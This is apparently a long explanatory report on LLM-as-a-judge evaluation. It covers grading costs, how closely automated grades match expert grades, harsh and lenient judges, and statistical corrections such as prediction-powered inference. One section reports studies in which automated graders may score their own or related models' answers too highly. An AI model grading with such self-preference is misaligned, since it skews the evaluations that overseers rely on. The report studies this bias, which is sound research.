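The automated grader costs seven times as much as the experts if a tester evaluates one model once. Its fixed cost per answer becomes very small when a company grades thousands of answers while developing a model.

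The tester breaks even sooner if each task is run several times or if the automated grader replaces several experts per answer. With three runs per task, each model produces 300 answers, and the tester breaks even on the third model. If three experts would otherwise have graded every answer, as in GDPval, the automated grader replaces $300 of expert work per answer, and the tester breaks even after 234 answers.

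The price of an automated grade hardly matters as long as it is far below the expert's. Raising it from $0.50 to $5 moves the break-even point from 704 answers to 737. The expert's price matters much more. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per item judged. At that price, recovering the same $70,000 would take 20,000 answers.

The calculation also assumes that the tester would otherwise have bought all those expert grades. Shah and colleagues' software produced about 57,600 notes across seven versions. If a clinician took five minutes to grade a note, at a cost of $8.33, the $91,900 of clinicians' time would be recovered after about 11,000 notes, during the second version. But grading all the notes by hand would have cost about $480,000, and a company without an automated grader would probably have graded a small sample instead. The automated grader would then save only the cost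 of grading that sample, and the remaining grades would be valuable only for the precision they add.

### What moves the break-even point

Rubrics count toward F only if experts would not have needed them. EuroExec's experts wrote checklists for their own grading, so a tester who switched to an LLM judge would already have the rubrics. If $40,000 of the $70,000 in the example pays for rubrics that experts would also use, the automated grader adds only $30,000 and breaks even after about 302 answers.

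PaperBench's rubrics took many tens of hours each, but human graders would have needed them too. The extra expert work for the automated judge was grading five attempts by hand, which costs $6,000 at 12 hours per attempt and $100 an hour. Leaving aside the engineers' time, the o3-mini judge recovers that cost on the sixth attempt it grades. The o1 judge saves only $370 per attempt, so it needs 17 attempts.

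Checking the judge again pushes the break-even point further away. A judge that worked on last year's models may misjudge new ones, which write differently and make subtler mistakes. Suppose the tester has experts grade r of the n answers from each new model. The number of models needed to break even becomes

F / (n(c_h − c_a) − r × c_h)

In the example, with 100 answers per model, the automated grader pays for itself after about 7 models if experts grade none of the answers by hand. If they grade 20 answers per model, that rises to about 9 models, and if they grade 50, it rises to about 14. If they grade all 100, the automated grader never pays for itself.

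A tester may also lose the judge if the company selling access to it withdraws or changes it. Scores from a new judge are not comparable with the old ones, so the tester has to grade the earlier answers again. If the tester has kept them, regrading 700 answers at $0.50 each costs only $350. For PaperBench, regrading three runs of six models on all 20 papers would cost about $23,800 at $66 per attempt. The tester can check the new judge against the old expert grades without paying experts again, at least until models' answers become very different from the ones the experts saw. Downloadable judges, such as gpt-oss-120b and Zheng and colleagues' own model, avoid the problem because nobody can withdraw a copy that the tester already has.

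The most serious risk is that the tasks become too easy before enough models have taken the test. The median score of Shah and colleagues' software rose from 84% to about 95% when they updated the underlying models, and at least a quarter of the new scores were 100%. A test with scores that high cannot measure much further improvement. If the 100-task test in the example lasts for only five models, the tester will have spent $70,250 on grading that experts would have done for $50,000.

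Harder tasks stay useful for longer but cost more to make. Zheng and colleagues had experts grade three models' answers to their candidate cases, and dropped the cases on which the models scored above 50%. The physicians' work on the dropped cases added to the cost of the cases that remained. Expert grading puts less money at risk, because a tester who pays by the grade can stop paying when the test stops being useful.

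## How closely do automated grades match expert grades?

Cheap automated grades are useful only if they are close to the grades experts would give. How close they are depends mainly on how much judgement the grading requires. When a rubric states the value that a spreadsheet should contain, a good LLM judge agrees with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other. When graders decide which of two reports is better, or how good an essay is, LLM judges agree with experts much less often, and experts also agree less with each other. An LLM judge can also rank answers roughly correctly but grade all of them far too harshly.

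### Criteria with a definite answer

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, report some of the highest agreement between automated and expert grades. Their test, from Google DeepMind, contains 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, maps, charts or medical images. One published task is to rank Nottingham's council buildings by suitability for rooftop solar panels. Each task has an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria. These state the expected value and how far an answer may deviate from it, so the automated judge does not have to solve the task. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the agent's files, views the pages as a reader would see them and runs code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas.

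To check the automated judge, the researchers took one piece of work from each of 50 tasks. Three experts graded each piece independently, without knowing which model had produced it, and the judge graded each piece three times. The judge's verdict on a criterion matched an expert's 96.2% of the time, while two experts' verdicts matched 99.8% of the time. The judge and an expert would have matched 57.6% of the time by chance, so the judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91.

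The judge disagreed with the experts' majority verdict on 3.8% of criteria. It wrongly passed 2.4% of criteria and wrongly failed 1.4%, so its errors largely cancel and raise a score by only about one percentage point. They would matter much more if a task counted as complete only when every criterion passed. With 71 criteria per task and independent errors, the judge would grade every criterion correctly on only about 6% of tasks. Singh and colleagues avoid all-or-nothing scoring for this reason.

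The study covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, which are mostly about facts and calculations. Agreement on minor formatting points could be different.

Physics questions with short answers give similar results. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers that three people had already marked. The answers were to school and textbook questions, most of them worth one or two marks. When the models had the correct solution, their marks were off by an average of 6.5% to 11.2% of the marks available, compared with 5.1% for a human marker. The 5.1% slightly understates human error, because each marker's own vote helped to decide the reference mark.

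The researchers also measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It was between 0.82 and 0.89 for these questions, and between 0.61 and 0.69 for 771 longer university exam questions, which the models marked without a solution. An older model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, had written all of these answers, and students' answers might be harder to mark. But the rank correlation was above 0.83 for 1,400 scientific plots, some of which students had made.

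### Judgements of overall quality

The automated grader for GDPval has a less well-defined job: choosing between a model's product and a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues write their measure of agreement on a piece of work as

E[1 − |H − A|]

Here H is an expert's grade and A is the automated grader's, each scored 1 for a win by the model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is the average over the available pairs of grades. The team measured agreement between experts by replacing A with a second expert's grade. The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

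The five-point gap is larger than it looks because much of the agreement would occur by chance. If a model wins half its comparisons, graders who choose at random agree about 50% of the time. The experts' agreement rate is about 21 points above that, and the automated grader's is about 16. Both rates were higher for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Some of that increase is also due to chance, because random agreement is more common when most verdicts are the same.

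*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 615 questions from business-school cases. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer needs advice on whether to promote an excellent clinician who does not fit the hospital's collaborative culture. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution.

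Three people with experience of grading such cases checked the automated judge. Each wrote their own checklist and used it to grade a model's answer before seeing the judge's checklist or score. The rank correlation between human and automated scores was 0.54, and the automated scores were 6.4 percentage points higher on average.

On ten questions, each graded by three people, the automated judge was within ten points of the human grade in 12 of 30 comparisons, and the humans were within ten points of each other in 14 of 30 pairs. On one question, the three people's scores for the same answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Ten questions are too few to tell whether the judge is as good as a human grader.

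After seeing the judge's reasoning, the graders rated 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is weaker evidence than their independent grades, because a plausible explanation can make a wrong score look reasonable.

The design explains part of the difference from MKA. Singh and colleagues gave everyone the same criteria, so they measured only whether graders apply a rubric in the same way, while Patel and colleagues let each person decide what a good answer should contain. Two property lawyers would probably agree on whether the bakery memo mentions registered post but might disagree on how much that should count.

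Essays were the hardest case in the physics study. Five experienced markers each graded 55 scripts of short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, so they hardly agreed on which scripts were better. The models initially gave an average mark of 52.4 out of 100, compared with the humans' 66.3. After the models received guidance and five marked example scripts, their average rose to 64.0. Each model was then off by an average of 3.0 to 5.9 marks, while two human markers typically differed by 6.84.

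The models still ranked the scripts in an order almost unrelated to the humans' order, so the results don't show that they had become better markers than the humans. They had learned from the examples what marks to expect, but not how to tell which essays deserved them. A rough calculation from the spread and reliability of the human marks suggests that giving every script the average mark would have been off by only about two marks, which is better than any of the models.

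### Do better instructions help?

Testers often try to make a judge more accurate by refining its instructions. Dev and colleagues compared five ways to do this on four sets of answers that experts had graded:

- The plain method gives the judge the experts' rubric in a single request.
- In metaprompting, an LLM first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- The list method sends a separate request for each item in the rubric.
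- Decomposition breaks broad criteria into smaller ones and gives each a weight.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for the wording that works best on invented practice answers.

The answers were 235 school essays, 48 biology answers, 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software, and 596 responses to harmful requests. The table gives the average error of one judge, GPT-4.1, as a percentage of the scoring scale. The list method and decomposition suit different kinds of rubric, so the researchers tried only one of them on each set.

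| Method | School essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List of items | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Decomposition | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The plain rubric was the most accurate method on three sets and almost tied for first on the essays, and it is the simplest to set up. However, some of the worst results look like breakdowns rather than slightly poorer grading. Four different models had exactly the same error, 18.8%, when they graded DNA orders with optimised prompts, which suggests that the prompts led all four to give every attempt the same grade. Dev and colleagues think the optimised prompts fitted the invented answers too closely. These results are a good reason to test an elaborate prompt against expert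 grades before using it, though a well-made one might still help.

Smaller models sometimes did better with the list method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% with the plain rubric to 15.5% with one request per item. All the judges in this study are now old models, and none are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The RAND team's nonexperts had an average error of 15.9% of the scale on the essays, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric, a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, the nonexperts' average error was 18.7%, compared with 12.0% for the judge. In the team's most cautious analysis of the biology grades, the judge's advantage was only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

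### Harsh and lenient judges

Newer models' grades are not necessarily closer to human marks. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven recent models grade 56 projects by third-year statistics students. For each project, a student chose a research question, found and analysed data, and wrote a paper. Teaching assistants had already marked the projects, and the comparison covers 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

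| Grader | Average difference from teaching assistants, in points | Correlation with teaching assistants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants' marks but were 41 points lower on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were the closest on average but had the lowest correlation. Opus would therefore be more useful to a teacher who wanted to know which projects were best, but its marks would badly mislead anyone judging the projects' average quality unless they knew about the 41-point gap and added it back.

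The models' mistakes explain only part of the gaps. The models used a slightly modified rubric and did not receive an execution report, which records whether a project's code runs. Teaching assistants may also be generous to students who are still learning, and the study does not report how much two assistants would differ on the same project. But all seven models graded under the same conditions, and their gaps ranged from 6 to 48 points, so the choice of model alone made a difference of more than 40 points.

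In other studies, judges have been too lenient. MKA's judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that experts passed. The judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the success rate that human graders did. Testers cannot know in advance whether a judge will be too lenient or too harsh, so they need expert grades on the same test to measure its error. If the error varies between models, it can also change their ranking, even when the agreement rate is high.

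### Self-preference

One reason grading errors vary between models is that an automated grader may score its own answers, or those of related models, too highly. It might give higher marks to a familiar style, or accept a mistake that it would also have made.

GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it graded capable OpenAI models. The difficulty of grading strong work does not fully explain this. The grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the study. Patwardhan and colleagues link the pattern to earlier evidence of self-preference. But an agreement rate does not show the direction of the errors, so it cannot prove that the grader favoured OpenAI's work.

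Alexander found that models gave their own final projects scores about 9 percentage points higher than other models gave the same projects. Some of this gap may have arisen because each model had revised its project twice in response to its own comments before the final grade, which moved the work towards what that model scores highly. There were also no expert grades for these projects, so the other models' scores may have been too low.

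Patel and colleagues found little sign that automated judges favour models from their own family. They regraded all 615 answers from each of three models using three judges, one from each model's family. The judges ranked the models in the same order, with almost the same relative gaps between them, which would be unlikely if each strongly favoured its own family. Checklists may reduce this bias because they leave less room for taste than choosing between two whole reports.

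Google DeepMind chose an OpenAI model to grade MKA to avoid bias towards Gemini. Singh and colleagues see no sign of bias towards OpenAI either, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models. This is weak evidence, because GPT-6 Astra might have come last by a wider margin under a neutral judge. A stronger check would measure the judge's errors against expert grades separately for each company's models.

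### Missing information and tasks the judge cannot do

Judges also make mistakes when they cannot see or use what an expert could. GDPval's automated grader has no internet access, so it cannot grade tasks that require the agent to find and download music. It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks, and it has trouble with sounds other than speech. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable for such reasons and excluded them when it calculated the 65.7% agreement rate. Some of the undeserved fails in MKA occurred because the judge read the code of an interactive page without running it.

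A correct solution is one of the most useful things to give an automated grader. In the physics study, it reduced the average error of the five models' combined mark on school and textbook questions from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%. But when the researchers altered the solutions, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying the answer by ten, the error rose to 31.6%. The models often gave almost no marks to correct answers that did not match the altered solution. A mistake in the solution can therefore be worse than having no solution, and it affects the grades of every model that takes the test.

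Without a reference, a judge has to find errors by itself. Alexander took a good data-science project, planted one error in each of seven copies, and had all seven models grade every copy three times. The unaltered project scored 95% on average. In one copy, the code generated random numbers and the paper presented them as real data from the US Geological Survey. The rubric required a score of zero for this, and six of the models gave zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 100%.

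The other six errors had little effect on the scores. When the project's main finding was wrong, the average score fell only to 92%. The rubric may not allow a large deduction for one wrong result, but Claude Opus 5.5 deducted nothing and gave the same 82% as before. A broken reference to a table left the average at 95%.

Judging research ideas is harder still, because no rubric can state which idea will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near 50%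 and one scored below it, so progress on other tasks had evidently not made models better at this one.

### When "experts are noisy too" is a good reply

Defenders of automated grading argue that a grader shouldn't be expected to match experts perfectly, because experts disagree with each other. This is reasonable for GDPval, where the automated grader agreed with an individual expert only five points less often than a second expert did. The argument doesn't apply to MKA's judge, because experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts. Nearly all the disagreements between that judge and the experts are therefore the judge's errors.

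The comparison is less fair when the judge and the experts are measured against different standards. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge on pass-or-fail criteria for language-teaching tasks, such as planning a lesson. The judge matched the majority verdict of teachers and other practitioners on 92.3% of 326 criteria, while two practitioners agreed with each other on 89.8% of verdicts. The judge's higher figure may not mean that it grades better, because a majority verdict is easier to match than an individual's. Edgell and colleagues give this warning about the chance-corrected versions of these figures.

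A rough calculation puts the two on the same footing. Suppose each practitioner gives the wrong verdict with probability p, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.898

This gives a p of about 5.4%, so a typical practitioner would match the correct verdict about 94.6% of the time. If the majority verdict is nearly always correct, the judge is slightly worse than a practitioner.

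When experts barely agree, their grades cannot validate an automated grader. The five markers of the physics essays agreed so little that even a grader that judged quality perfectly could expect a correlation of only about 0.4 with their average grade. The models' correlations were near zero, which is poor even by that standard, but reaching 0.4 would not have proved much either. The tester would first need more reliable expert grades, from more markers or a clearer rubric.

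The reply also doesn't address bias. A biased automated judge may grade a single answer as well as one expert does, yet give a less accurate average over a whole test than a panel of experts would.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal procedure for comparing an LLM judge with human annotators (people who label or grade items), whose own grades are noisy. The test requires at least three annotators to grade the same sample, and it determines whether the judge represents the group as well as the individual annotators do.

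The tester first sets aside one annotator, say lawyer A from a group of three. For each memo, the tester checks whether lawyer A or the judge comes closer to the grades of the other two lawyers. The closer one wins the memo, and a tie counts as a win for both. Let ρ_J be the share of memos that the judge wins and ρ_A the share that lawyer A wins. The judge beats lawyer A if the data show, beyond what chance could easily explain, that

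ρ_J > ρ_A − ε

The tester then repeats this for lawyers B and C and applies a statistical correction for running several comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The parameter ε accounts for cost by setting how much quality the tester will give up for cheaper and faster grades. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more.

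The outcome can depend on the choice of ε. Suppose that on 100 memos the judge and lawyer A tie 80 times, the judge wins 8 times and the lawyer wins 12 times. Then ρ_J is 0.88, ρ_A is 0.92, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.045. If ε is 0.2, the judge is 0.16 above the threshold, or about 3.6 standard errors, and beats the lawyer. If ε is 0.1, the judge is 0.06 above the threshold, or about 1.3 standard errors, which is not enough to beat the lawyer. With 400 memos and the same proportions, that margin would be about 2.7 standard errors, and the judge would probably beat the lawyer at this ε too.

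The parameter ε makes the trade-off explicit, but the test doesn't show how to convert a saving of $99.50 per memo into an ε of 0.2. The right value also depends on the consequences of a wrong grade. The test counts how often the judge loses but ignores the direction of its errors. If all 12 of the judge's losses were undeserved passes, the judge could inflate the pass rate by about 12 points and still beat the lawyer at an ε of 0.2.

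## How many expert grades can a cheap grader save?

A tester with thousands of automated grades and a few expert ones can use the expert grades to measure the automated grader's bias and subtract it. The corrected score is usually more accurate than a score based on the expert grades alone, so the tester needs fewer expert grades. The saving is often small. An LLM judge that agrees with experts about as often as GDPval's automated grader does can reduce the number of expert grades needed by only about a tenth. Savings can be much larger when a rubric or a reference answer makes grading easy.

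### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction, reaching that limit when all of its errors go the same way. Suppose a judge agrees with lawyers on 85% of each model's memos. If 60% of one model's memos are good and all the judge's errors on that model are undeserved passes, the model scores 75%. If 70% of a second model's memos are good and all the judge's errors on that model are undeserved fails, it scores 55%, which puts it 20 points behind the worse model.

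Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points here. The best models often differ by only a few points, so a judge would need to agree with experts more than 99% of the time on every model to guarantee their order.

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes/no questions by answering them itself and marking any different answer wrong. It answers 80 correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks the models' correct answers wrong and their mistakes right. Model A therefore scores 95 instead of 85, and model B scores 85 instead of 95.

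Dorner and colleagues produced this reversal with GPT-4, which answers 84% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They took Claude Sonnet's answers and corrected some of the mistakes to create two imaginary models that were 5 and 10 points better. Grading against GPT-4's answers ranked the three in reverse order. In a more realistic trial, Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, judged ten leading models and got their order badly wrong. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random ranked them almost correctly.

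More questions do not remove this kind of error. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge received a few example verdicts before grading answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 points. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a judge's errors tend to recur, so asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote does not reliably remove them either.

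High agreement can also make a false finding look convincing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between groups that were truly equal. In one case the judge's kappa was 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", yet tests on its raw scores found a difference about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

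Prediction-powered inference corrects the average of many cheap grades using a few reference grades. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2023. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) had already used essentially the same method to correct older automatic metrics.

Suppose a model has written 1,000 memos. Lawyers grade a random sample of n = 100, and the judge grades both this sample and the other N = 900. The tester averages the judge's grades on the 900 memos, then adds the average difference between the lawyers' grades and the judge's on the 100:

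corrected score = (judge's average on N memos) + (average of s − s̃ on n memos)

Here s is the lawyer's grade for a memo and s̃ is the judge's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the judge passes 70% of the 900 memos, and on the sample the lawyers pass 58 and the judge passes 66, the correction is −8 points and the corrected score is 62%.

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. Writing E for the expected value, the judge's part cancels:

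E[s̃] + E[s] − E[s̃] = E[s]

The cancellation works however bad the judge is, but only if the memos the lawyers grade are a random sample. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's instructions after looking at those memos, because the judge would then do unusually well on them and the correction would be too small.

The variance of the corrected score is

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n

The first term is very small when there are many cheap grades. The second depends on how much the gap between the lawyer's grade and the judge's varies from memo to memo. A judge that raised every grade by the same amount would add nothing to this term, and a single expert grade would be enough to correct the judge's grades.

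When the judge is poor, the differences can vary more than the lawyers' grades do, and the correction makes the score less accurate than the lawyers' average alone. The remedy is to give the judge's grades a weight, λ:

corrected score = (experts' average on n) + λ × (judge's average on N − judge's average on n)

In the example, this is 58% + λ × (70% − 66%). The judge passed a smaller share of the memos in the sample than in the rest, so the sample was probably a little worse than average, and the lawyers' 58% is probably a little low. A weight of 0 leaves the estimate at 58%, a weight of 0.5 gives 60%, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier answer of 62%.

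The weight that minimises the variance is

λ* = Cov(s, s̃) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(s̃))

where Cov(s, s̃) is the covariance, which is large when the lawyer and the judge tend to pass the same memos. With this weight, the corrected score never has a higher variance than the experts' average. In practice the tester has to estimate λ* from the expert-graded sample. This adds a small bias that Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, found to be negligible. The estimate is unreliable when the sample is very small, so Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades for each model or condition.

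### The ceiling on savings

With unlimited cheap grades and the best weight, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times that of the experts' average, where ρ is the correlation between cheap and reference grades. Each expert grade then does the work of

1/(1 − ρ²)

expert grades without the judge. Put another way, the tester can reach the same accuracy with a share ρ² fewer expert grades. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail grades, unless it also uses information about the individual tasks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the method with the older approach of estimating how often the judge passes good and bad answers. They proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples, even without the weight.

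The correlation is easy to calculate in a balanced case, where half the memos deserve a pass and the judge is equally likely to err on good and bad ones. The expert and the judge then both pass a given memo with probability r/2, so the covariance is r/2 − 1/4. Each grade has a variance of 1/4, and therefore

ρ = (r/2 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 2r − 1

The table applies this to 100 expert grades and an unlimited number of cheap ones.

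| | Judge agrees 85% of the time | Judge agrees 66% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ρ | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Typical error with expert grades alone | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical error with the judge at full weight | 3.9 points | 5.8 points |
| Typical error with the judge at the best weight | 3.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Gain, 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.96 | 1.11 |
| Share of expert grades saved | 49% | 10% |

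The second judge resembles GDPval's automated grader, except that GDPval also allows ties. It agrees with experts on two-thirds of items but saves only a tenth of their grades, because random verdicts would agree on half the items. Giving the judge's verdicts full weight makes the score worse.

Newer judges of chatbot answers give similar results. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences across about 55,000 comparisons. On the same assumptions, it would save about 13% of the human grades. Zhou and colleagues measured the savings directly with GPT-4 and found 12.2% on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 11.9% on MT-Bench. With a much smaller judge trained on human preferences about other models' answers, they raised these figures to 24.8% and 12.6%. They also repeated the evaluation 1,000 times with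 random samples, and the errors fell almost exactly as much as ρ² predicts.

The real gain is smaller than the ceiling when cheap grades are limited. If T is the total number of items the judge grades, including those the experts also grade, Arawjo gives the gain as

1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T))

With 100 expert grades and the 85% judge, the gain is 1.32 if T is 200 and 1.79 if T is 1,000. Each extra item also needs a run, which costs about 76 cents on GDPval but about $400 on PaperBench. On PaperBench, the extra runs could easily cost more than the expert grades they save.

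As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. In the balanced case, these thresholds correspond to agreement rates of about 82% and 72%.

### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues covers the newest models, which may be more capable than any available judge. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Using the judge can therefore reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most half, however many cheap grades the tester collects.

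The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many errors as there are bad answers. Suppose the lawyers rate 90 of 100 memos as good, and the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. In the best case, it rejects all ten bad memos and also ten good ones. Half of its rejections are correct, ρ² is 0.44, and the gain is 1.8. In the worst case, it passes every memo, which also gives 90% agreement but saves no expert grades.

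The same limit applies to tests that models nearly always fail, because swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" does not change ρ². For example, the Center for AI Safety's judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human graders gave it 6.25%. If both graded the same projects, they disagreed on at least 11.65% of them and so agreed on at most about 88%. A grader that failed every project would have agreed with the humans on about 94%. The judge could therefore at most have doubled the value of the human grades.

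Dorner and colleagues used real grades to calculate the largest possible gains. On MMLU, three judges marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The gain stayed below two except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the tested model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 chose between pairs of answers, and experts' majority votes were the reference. Gains came close to two for some of the six models but stayed below it. On TruthfulQA, gains were below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

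All these models are now old, and the MMLU experiment is unfavourable to judges because it makes judging exactly as hard as answering. But the theorem does not depend on the models' age, so the same limit applies to a new judge if its agreement rate is below the tested model's score.

### Noise in the experts' grades

So far, the calculations have treated each expert grade as the right answer, but some of a judge's apparent errors are really the expert's. Chaganty and colleagues separate the two with the formula

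gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ_f² + γ)

Here ρ_f is the correlation between the judge's grades and the average grades that an unlimited panel of experts would give. The ratio γ is the variance from experts disagreeing about the same work divided by the variance in the quality of the work.

The rough variances from earlier for GDPval were 0.146 and 0.104, so γ is about 1.4. The grader's correlation of 0.32 with a single expert therefore corresponds to about 0.50 with the panel. The grader is better than its 66% agreement rate suggests, but the gain is still 1.11 because the tester has to measure the grader's bias with the same noisy expert grades.

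Noise in the experts' grades also limits the gain from a better automated grader. Even a grader that always gave the panel's average could not achieve a gain above (1 + γ)/γ, or about 1.7 for GDPval. Averaging three experts' grades for each item would raise the present grader's gain from 1.11 to about 1.20, but it would triple the cost of each reference grade.

A clearer question can be a cheaper way to reduce noise. When Chaganty and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.0, which limits the gain to a factor of 2. When they asked workers to correct the summaries and measured the amount of editing, γ fell to 0.36 and the limit rose to 3.8. Editing cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for rating. Savings across their tasks were still only 7% to 13%, because the automatic metrics of 2018 were poor.

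Noise probably explains part of the difference between the two MT-Bench results. Zhou and colleagues' saving of 11.9% is a gain of only 1.14, while Dorner and colleagues found possible gains close to two. Dorner and colleagues used majority votes and dropped ties, which removes many of the least consistent grades. They also pooled each model's comparisons with all its opponents, some of which were easy to tell apart from it.

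### When judging is easier than doing

The theorem's most important assumption is that the judge errs at least as often as the tested model. A weaker model can still err less often as a judge, because testers can give it help that the tested model did not have. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, the judge receives a reference solution and scores ten aspects of each answer, such as whether it identifies the legal issues. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the judge sees the source material and answers yes-or-no questions about each piece of work. Other judges can run code, which is often easier than writing it.

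Dorner and colleagues accept this reply and extend the theorem to cover it. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the tested model, where ε is at most 1, the gain is at most 2/ε. That limit is 4 for a judge that makes half as many errors as the model and 20 for one that makes a tenth as many.

MKA, Google DeepMind's test of professional work, shows that a detailed rubric can make judging much easier. Experts marked about 34% of the sampled criteria as failed, and the judge disagreed with their majority verdict on only 3.8% of the criteria. The judge's error rates on passed and failed criteria give a ρ² of about 0.84 and a gain of about 6, so the judge could save more than 80% of the expert verdicts. This estimate is rough because it treats the criteria as independent, when criteria for the same piece of work are often related. But the gain is far above the factor of two, and it comes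 from current models.

This advantage shrinks as models improve. If a future model failed only 4% of MKA's criteria and the judge still erred on 4%, the factor-of-two limit would apply again. To keep the advantage, either the judge has to improve as fast as the models it grades or the rubric has to become harder.

Two other assumptions matter less. The first is that the judge gives only a pass or a fail. A judge can also report how confident it is, and when Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, its gains rose consistently. They stayed below two for stronger models, as a second theorem predicts, and slightly exceeded two for a model that was five points less accurate than the judge. The second assumption, which both theorems make, is that experts also grade pass or fail. For scores on a longer scale, Chen and colleagues show that a more flexible correction can sometimes do better than a single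 weight.

The results also assume that experts grade a simple random sample. Testers can instead divide the tasks into groups and correct the judge's scores separately in each group, which helps if the judge is reliable on some subjects and not on others. Dorner and colleagues tried this with MMLU's 57 subjects. The gain was below a factor of two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, a weaker model.

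Ranking sites also choose each comparison based on earlier results. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapted prediction-powered inference to this kind of sampling. In synthetic experiments, they cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision, partly by favouring comparisons between models that are cheaper to run. They also proved that a site with an imperfect judge must keep collecting some human comparisons at random for its ranking to be reliable.

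### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

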